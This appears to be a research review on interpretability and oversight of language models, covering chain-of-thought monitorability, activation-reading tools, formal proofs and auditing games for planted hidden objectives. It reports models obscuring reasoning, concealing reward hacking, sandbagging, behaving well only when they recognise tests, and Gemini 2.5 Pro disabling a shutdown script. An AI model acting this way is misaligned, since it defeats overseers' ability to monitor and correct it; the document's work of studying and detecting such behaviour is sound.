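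The reply also uses a different standard, *monitorability*, which is how well someone can detect a particular thing about a model's behaviour, such as an attempt to cheat. Reasoning can be good enough for that without being a complete account of the computation. Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites work showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

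In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring a model's chain of thought useful but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions about new models would affect monitoring. One reason it might be fragile is that the next model may easily do silently a task that today's model can only do by writing out its reasoning.

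### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Language models seem to be getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave it no chance to work things out in its output. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle without written reasoning, measured by how long people would take, may have grown about tenfold.

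OpenAI measured monitorability by having a second model read a record of what Astra did and answer a question about it. In some tests, for instance, the monitor had to say whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score depends on two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

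When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed but remained when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. On one set of health questions, a planted change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On coding tasks that could not be completed properly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording is necessarily deliberate concealment.

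Astra can also control what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the share that complied was:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. The text gave no indication of how the model had found the answer.

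But this was a recall question, which a model can answer without writing out any steps. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task required. METR's argument therefore still holds for Astra, but it applies to fewer tasks.

OpenAI had not established why control had increased so much. It was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalised the chains of thought directly. It found that control rose during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can each increase control. Models that predict text better before reinforcement learning also reason better without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI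 calls these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

### Reasons given afterwards

An explanation that a model gives after answering is less reliable in one respect than reasoning it writes beforehand, because the answer can't depend on it. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but the model computed the sum in a very different way.

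However, a model's attention layers can read activations from earlier tokens, so an accurate report of its earlier computation is possible. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers reported evidence in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that language models can introspect on their internal states. They added a pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model did so about a fifth of the time. The researchers knew the right answer because they had added the concept themselves, but the reasons behind a model's ordinary decisions are rarely known.

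A model's final answer can also differ from the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this divergence in models with downloadable weights. The difference can go in either direction. On a few of OpenAI's tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted hint more often than Sol's did, even though Astra's chains of thought were generally less informative.

### Reading activations as words

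Instead of relying on what a model writes, researchers can try to read words from its activations. The simplest method is the *logit lens*. A transformer's last step turns the final running total into a score for every token, and the logit lens applies that step to the running total at an earlier layer:

readout = softmax(*W*_U × norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the running total, norm is the model's usual rescaling, *W*_U is its table for turning totals into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method requires no training, but it assumes that every layer represents information the same way as the final layer. When that is false, as it often is in early layers, the resulting words make no sense.

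The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for what the later layers do. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model's last step reads the first as "Texas" and the second as "rhyme". If the later layers swap the two numbers, an early activation of (0, 1) arrives as (1, 0) and leads the model to say "Texas". The logit lens would read it as "rhyme". The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a table, *J*, that performs the swap:

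readout = softmax(*W*_U × norm(*J* × *h*))

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Each entry of the derivative measures how a small change in one number at the early layer affects one number at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged these effects over tokens in 1,000 prompts. Averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on context. In the prompt about Dallas, strengthening "Texas" makes the model more likely to say "Austin", but in another prompt it might make "cowboys" more likely. Averaging over many prompts leaves mainly a tendency to say "Texas".

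When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, though neither word was in the prompt or the output. To check such readings, they measured how strongly an activation pointed towards two words, swapped the two amounts without changing anything else, and looked at the effect on the model. When they suppressed all the lens patterns, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complicated reasoning. They also tried the lens on models they knew had been trained to misbehave, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one disposed to write malicious code.

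The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, though the researchers describe extensions for phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Token patterns also outnumber the numbers in an activation, so many combinations of words can describe the same activation. The researchers choose a combination of only a few words, but how few is partly arbitrary.

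Because *J* stands in for all the later layers, a readout shows what an activation tends to make the model output, which can differ from what the activation already represents. If those layers usually turn "Dallas" into "Texas", the readout of an activation that represents only Dallas could include "Texas" before the model has computed it.

Outside reviewers found the method promising. The invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens detects something significant, but warns that analysis done after the fact is easy to overinterpret.

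In October, Anthropic described a revision called the J++ lens. The original average gives every token position equal weight, including some whose derivatives are very noisy. The revision sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate *J* for each cluster and combines them with learned weights:

*J*₊₊ = *w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + …

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The revision also calculates the derivatives differently and filters out spurious words. Filtering makes the lists easier to read, but its designer has to decide in advance which words are spurious. In Anthropic's tests, the revision revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, although Anthropic presents this as an early result.

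### Asking another model about the activations

A lens gives a list of words, and people have to guess how the words are related. An *activation oracle* instead answers questions in sentences. It is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input. For example, someone can give it activations from the middle of a conversation and ask what the other model is trying to do.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on three kinds of task: answering questions about activations, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the text before or after the tokens the activations came from. The third kind needs no human labels, because the right answer is already in the text. Adding more varied tasks consistently improved the oracles.

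Karvonen and colleagues checked the answers in situations that were unlike the training data and where they already knew the truth. In one, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, where it had to lead the user to a secret word, "tree", without saying it. An oracle that read the model's activations revealed both the goal and the word.

Šekrst and Geld's paper on identifying without explaining examines natural language autoencoders, which include a built-in check. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the words contain the necessary information, but not that they explain the activation. A description that repeated the prompt could do very well, since the model computed the activation from the prompt.

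### When the translator fills in the answer

Activation oracles have a similar problem. Suppose someone gives an oracle the activations from the Dallas question and asks which state the model is representing. The oracle may recover the word "Dallas" from the activations, infer that Dallas is in Texas, and answer "Texas". It would give that answer even if the model had memorised the whole question and never represented Texas. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this *text inversion*, and points out that an oracle can match one that truly reads the activations by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. Training an oracle to predict nearby text probably makes it better at this shortcut.

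The paper proposes partial improvements to training, including better conversations, activations from several layers and tokens at once, and text that the studied model wrote itself. According to the paper, a better training task that needs no labels would probably help more. More accurate answers would not by themselves show that the oracle had stopped guessing, so the checks have to distinguish what the oracle reads in the activations from what it infers.

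The easiest check is to put the same questions to a model that sees the text but not the activations. If that model answers 80% of them correctly and the oracle answers 85%, the oracle does only slightly better than a model can from the text alone. Even the Taboo result needs this comparison, because a model could guess "tree" from a conversation full of clues about leaves and trunks.

A stricter test keeps the text identical and changes only the model's internals. Researchers could train two copies of a model with different secret words, "tree" and "boat", and feed both copies the same conversation. An oracle that relied on the text couldn't tell them apart. Researchers could also replace the Texas pattern with California's, as in the experiment on Haiku, and see whether the oracle's answer changed. Finally, they could give the oracle only activations from an unrelated prompt and see whether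 it still gave the expected answer.

An oracle could pass all of these tests and still describe information the model doesn't use. Like a probe, it shows only that the information is present. Researchers still have to intervene on the model being explained to find out whether that information affects the output.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested, so its written reasoning could not be the only evidence of that awareness. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each test transcript, and a judge score the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude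 Opus 5.5.

Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge can find a convincing connection between an internal reading and a choice even if the model would have made the same choice anyway. A possible check comes from the work on the Jacobian lens, in which researchers removed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" from a model during tests, and it sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well.

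## What can be proved about a model with the help of an explanation

When researchers replaced Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which confirmed the two-step explanation for one prompt. An auditor usually needs evidence that an explanation probably holds on similar inputs, or proof that it holds for every input in a stated set. Most of the evidence about features and circuits in language models covers only the cases tested.

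### From tests to probabilities

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts independently from a model's everyday traffic and finds no failures. If the true failure rate on such prompts is *p*, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 0.03%. A model that answers ten million such prompts a day could still fail on about 3,000 of them.

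The bound covers only the kind of prompt the tester drew. If every prompt gave the year as 2023, the bound doesn't apply to vulnerable code the model writes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It doesn't cover attackers either, because they choose prompts they expect to work.

Testers can treat an explanation the same way, counting each wrong prediction as a failure, but rare events cause trouble here too. One of the measures Yan and colleagues analyse for neuron labels is the chance that a neuron is more active on an image containing the concept than on one without it. If a fraction ρ of *n* images contain the concept, the measured value lies within

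√( ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)*n* )

of the true one, except with probability δ. For 10,000 images and a δ of 5%, that is 2.7 percentage points if half the images contain the concept. If one in a thousand does, it is 43 points, which is close to useless. Dangerous behaviour is often rare in just this way.

Showing that a claim holds for every input requires either trying them all, as the lender can with its four combinations of income and postcode, or a proof. Programs called verifiers compute limits on a network's output over a set of inputs by carrying ranges of numbers through the network layer by layer. For example, if one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 0.5, the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 2. Someone still has to define the set of inputs and state the property precisely, which is easy for "the score stays above 0.5" and very hard for "the code is not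 vulnerable".

### Showing that something is absent

A researcher can support the claim that a model contains a particular mechanism by finding the mechanism, altering it and observing the predicted effect. The claim that a model contains nothing harmful is harder to support, because it covers every mechanism and every input that might activate one. If a search finds nothing harmful, the model may be harmless, or the harmful part may have been inactive on the test prompts or hidden in an error term.

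Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that an SAE or transcoder can match the model closely and still fail to represent an unsafe feature. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Researchers don't have to search for every possible mechanism in a network if they can prove that the part they haven't explained is too weak to change the output, whatever it contains.

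### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single attention head and no MLP layers. There are only about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a computer can run them all. This proves each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.9%, without requiring any understanding of the network.

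Gross and colleagues found from the weights that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

This lets a proof cover many sequences at once. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. So, ignoring small effects of position, a model that outputs 50 for both "50, 10, 10, 30" and "50, 20, 20, 30" must also output 50 for "50, 10, 20, 30". The proof then only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also group many of the smaller numbers together and use the worst case in the group each time.

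| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with two parts of the model bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a model scores the right answer 5 points above the next-highest answer. If the unexplained part provably reduces this lead by at most 2, the answer is certain to be right. If the best provable limit is 6, the sequence has to count as a possible error, even if the real reduction is only 0.3.

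The last two rows show how much one piece of knowledge can help. For example, two parts of a model might both depend on *y*. The first contributes 5 when *y* is 0 and 1 when *y* is 1, while the second contributes 0 and 4 respectively. Their total is always 5, but adding the worst case of each gives 1 + 0 = 1, which would require *y* to be 1 and 0 at once. Gross and colleagues recovered much of this kind of loss by moving the shared variation into one part before taking the worst cases.

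Often nobody knows how the errors from the parts an explanation leaves out combine. In these transformers, the rule "larger numbers get more attention" was about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the relevant matrix. But that matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network.

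The guarantees provide a way to grade an explanation without asking people whether it sounds right. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, although how closely they followed it accounted for at most about 41% of the variation in tightness. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

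### Applying the method to other networks

Compact proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. Researchers had proposed two different algorithms to explain networks trained on finite groups, which are mathematical systems such as the ways of shuffling five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted both explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new one gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. Such results are a better reason to prefer an explanation than how natural it sounds, though two explanations could still do equally well.

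Writing such proofs by hand for every model and task would be slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one from a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. The error limit for each layer depends on the layer before it:

ε_ℓ ≤ *K*_ℓ × ε_(ℓ−1) + *e*_ℓ

Here *K*_ℓ is the largest factor by which layer ℓ can magnify a difference, and *e*_ℓ is the new error it introduces. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers would be about 102. The method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model.

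Some of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and a proof that considers them one at a time misses their combined effect. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of a neuron's total input from features. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. At one setting of the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in the layer tested, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the model being explained.

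In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier on proposed circuits from small image classifiers. They joined each network to a copy of its proposed circuit so that both received the same image. The verifier then checked whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small neighbourhood around the test images.

Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by testing sample images stayed within the tolerance across the whole neighbourhood. When Hadad and colleagues used the verifier during the search, every circuit did, and the circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the average size rose from 16 to 19 filters. The average search time rose from 0.2 seconds to about 50 minutes, which suggests that the method is far from usable on a chatbot.

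### How far paraphrasing can change the features

Ladner and Althoff applied verification to the SAEs and transcoders used on language models. They reasoned that if a sentence keeps its meaning, a robust model should keep roughly the same active features. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles, chose an ambiguous word in each, and paraphrased the text before it. For the smallest change, they replaced one word with a synonym, and for the largest, they used a language model to rephrase the sentence.

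For each number in the activations at the chosen word, they recorded the lowest and highest values across the paraphrases. These ranges define a box containing every combination of values within them. They then searched the box for the activations that most changed the list of the 20 strongest features. The overlap in the table is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged across layers. Two lists of 20 with 10 features in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

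| Model | Tool | Overlap after one synonym | Overlap after full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

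Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% and 95% in overlap, but those figures match only the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, the least stable tool in the table.

None of these results comes directly from a paraphrased sentence. A box includes combinations of activations that real sentences may never produce, just as the point (1, 1) lay outside the circle of activations in Grant and colleagues' example. This caution also applies to the most alarming case, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" using laboratory equipment. Four of the request's eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. The box was defined partly by replacing "someone" with "somebody", and a search inside it found activations for which all four dropped out of the top eight. The features that replaced them concerned things like professional accountability and mathematical operations. An auditor relying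 on feature labels might then approve the request, but Ladner and Althoff do not report that the synonym alone had this effect.

Stable features would not be enough anyway. An SAE that reported the same harmless features for every input would have a perfect overlap and be worthless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far the replacement network could depart from the model. For a transcoder, they looked for the smallest δ such that

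every entry of |MLP(*x*) − transcoder(*x*)| ≤ δ, for every *x* in the box

For an SAE, *x* is compared with its reconstruction. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on δ, and a verifier proves an upper bound. For the SAE on the first Llama layer tested, with one word replaced by a synonym, the median bounds were 0.055 and 0.225. The gap generally widened in later layers, and on GPT-2 it was larger for transcoders than for SAEs. The worst cases found by searching also grew with depth, so the trend was not just a result of cautious verification.

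Retraining the SAE can narrow the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the size of its possible errors across the box, leaving GPT-2 unchanged. The certified limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, but some accuracy was lost on the original sentences.

This is a large improvement, but from a poor starting point. The median certified limit was still about 50 after training, even though the median box extended at most about 0.7 either side of its centre. The gain also depended on the size of the region. In a separate test with boxes extending only 0.01 in each direction, the retrained SAE's certified limit was almost three times the original's.

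Even after training, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed by the verifier to remain. The SAE may not be the cause, because GPT-2 changed its own prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful explanation should change with it. The results therefore show that current feature readings are fragile, but not how much of this comes from the SAE and how much from the model.

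All these guarantees apply to one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff would need to show that every possible output of one block falls inside the region they verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region was about five times too small.

### The cost of finding the smallest explanation

People generally want the shortest correct explanation, but finding it can take a lot of computation. For a single decision, one natural choice is the smallest set of inputs whose values determine the output regardless of the other inputs. In a perceptron, this set is easy to find by ranking the inputs by how much changing each one could push the output toward a different decision, then fixing them in order, starting with the largest, until the remaining inputs can't change the decision.

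With more layers, checking even one candidate set means determining whether any combination of values for the other inputs could change the output. Fifty other yes-or-no inputs have about a thousand trillion combinations. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved that the problem can be solved efficiently for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) reached similar conclusions about many versions of the search for circuits.

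Hadad and colleagues give an example of how a simple search, which removes one component at a time, can go wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its active components are 1. Three of those components compute B, A and A. The two copies of A cancel, so the three together output B. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so the search stops with all three still in place. But removing both copies of A leaves a circuit with one component that works just as well.

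Weaker kinds of minimality take fewer checks to guarantee. For a network with 1,000 components, about ten checks can find a working circuit with at least one component it would fail without. Finding a circuit that would fail if any single component were removed can take on the order of a million checks. Finding the smallest circuit by trying every subset would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks, and each check may be slow.

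These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every possible network (if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe), but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Hadad and colleagues' own method for finding the smallest circuits includes an NP-complete step, which is hard in the worst case, yet existing software often solves it quickly. An explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest one to be true. But even if hard cases are unusual, a given chatbot could still be one of them.

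### Networks small enough to understand completely

Very small networks offer a more direct test of whether full understanding is possible. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

ARC asks whether someone can use a network's structure to estimate its accuracy as efficiently as by running it on random examples. For full understanding, it also counts the surprising facts the explanation relies on, with one bit for each yes-or-no fact. The total should not exceed the amount of selection training applied to the weights. This limit prevents a long list of coincidences from passing as an explanation.

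| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The 10-weight network compares two numbers by multiplying each by a coefficient and subtracting. In some regions the two coefficients should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation used about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of selection involved.

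The 432-weight network has 16 neurons. ARC found that one of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and that others compute similar maximums with one recent number omitted. This accounted for five neurons, but most of the other 11 had denser connections. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate, but it couldn't match most of the trained neurons to that network's algorithm or use its partial explanation to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

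ARC's standard is demanding, and an engineer could reasonably be satisfied with less. Running the 432-weight network on random sequences already gives its accuracy with little computation. Estimates based on the weights would be more valuable for failures too rare to appear in 10,000 tests, and estimating such small probabilities is one of ARC's aims. Many of Gross and colleagues' bounds were so loose because they were calculated as if every unexplained error did the most harm possible. An estimate can avoid that assumption, although it doesn't guarantee how the model will perform.

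Researchers have made some progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) used the weights to calculate how a network transforms the distribution of its inputs. For wide networks, this method estimated the average output more accurately than random sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. When ARC published AlgZoo, it said that matching random sampling on the trained 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough.

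## What explanations have contributed to safety audits

An explanation of a chatbot may lead an auditor to a problem that ordinary testing misses, even though nobody can yet prove that the explanation holds for every prompt. Researchers can check whether explanations help by running an auditing game, in which they plant a problem in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

### Searching for planted behaviour

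Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted) and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. Google DeepMind researchers later listed extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which SAEs had proved useful. But Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's internals, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One model and four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the objective.

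Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got round this in *AuditBench* by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another appears to solve impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained further not to confess it.

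The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the overall results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Successful runs |
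|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Adding a pattern for honesty to the activations | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools studied the model only through its responses to prompts, which a second language model wrote. When the auditing agent wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. These techniques also need more access than most outsiders have, because a public chat window doesn't let people remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply.

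Internal tools did help with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For these models, five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, which explicitly penalised confessions, the agent did nearly four percentage points worse with internal tools than without them. The pattern for honesty hurt the agent's results partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

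SAEs had one clear success, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 with an SAE, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. However, two of the outside tools succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles in 14. No internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write users' messages, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

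The agent, Haiku 4.5, sometimes failed to use good evidence from the SAE. On the model that wrote in test answers, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent or a human expert might have done better, so the results partly measure Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator. The SAE tool also read activations from only 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that depends on context.

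Other features of the benchmark probably favoured internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerged over all of training might be more spread out. They cite earlier work in which an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. An auditor can use that method only if the developer has kept a suitable earlier version of the model.

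Testing models from the outside has failed too. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who had access only to inputs and outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. An auditor who relied only on the methods at the top of the table could miss such a model.

### SAE detectors and simple probes

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a detector. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs made better detectors than linear probes, which use a single weighted sum of the activations. The task was to identify prompts in which the user wanted to do harm, based on activations from Gemma 2 9B.

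The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones, while a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to go wrong. They tested this expectation on new collections of prompts and on jailbreaks missing from the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

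Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit its own training data. One using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where it was supposed to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

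Part of the trouble was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by nearly 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE may have failed to learn some of the relevant concepts, which would fit Korznikov and colleagues' finding that most SAE designs missed the great majority of planted patterns. It is also possible that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to capture it.

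SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their dataset. An early version of the detector relied heavily on a feature for question marks, which led them to notice that their harmless examples included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which probably improved the linear probe as well. But simpler tools might have caught the same problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results without SAEs when looking for misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

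The comparison is weak evidence about whether auditors should look inside models, because a linear probe also reads activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples. People can collect thousands of harmful and harmless requests, but nobody has a labelled set of a new model's sincere and deceptive thoughts. SAEs don't need labels, so Smith and colleagues still thought they were promising for investigating strange behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

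### Google DeepMind's change of direction

By December 2025, the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of features, without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. The team now recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable test on today's models that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

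The main example of explanations contributing to a safety audit comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers at the company subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

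This is the best case so far of an internal method revealing something that a developer's ordinary tests had missed. The 8% is still hard to interpret. The true rate in real use could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness, or lower, because altering activations can cause behaviour that the model would never show by itself. Subtracting unrelated patterns of the same size would help to distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic's researchers needed only a rough idea of what the pattern represented, and SAEs did not provide a better one.

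In another investigation, the DeepMind team explained a model's behavior without any internal tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

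### One layer among several

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he now thinks neither interpretability nor testing a model's outputs can provide highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to think interpretability was a realistic route to such safeguards, based on the common argument that a deceptive model could fake its outputs much more easily than its thoughts. But current interpretability tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything, and they can't show that a deceptive mechanism is absent.

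A reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another reader answered that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. The proposal would also work only if the understood part could function by itself. Replacement networks, which come closest to this, still rely on error terms to match the original model.

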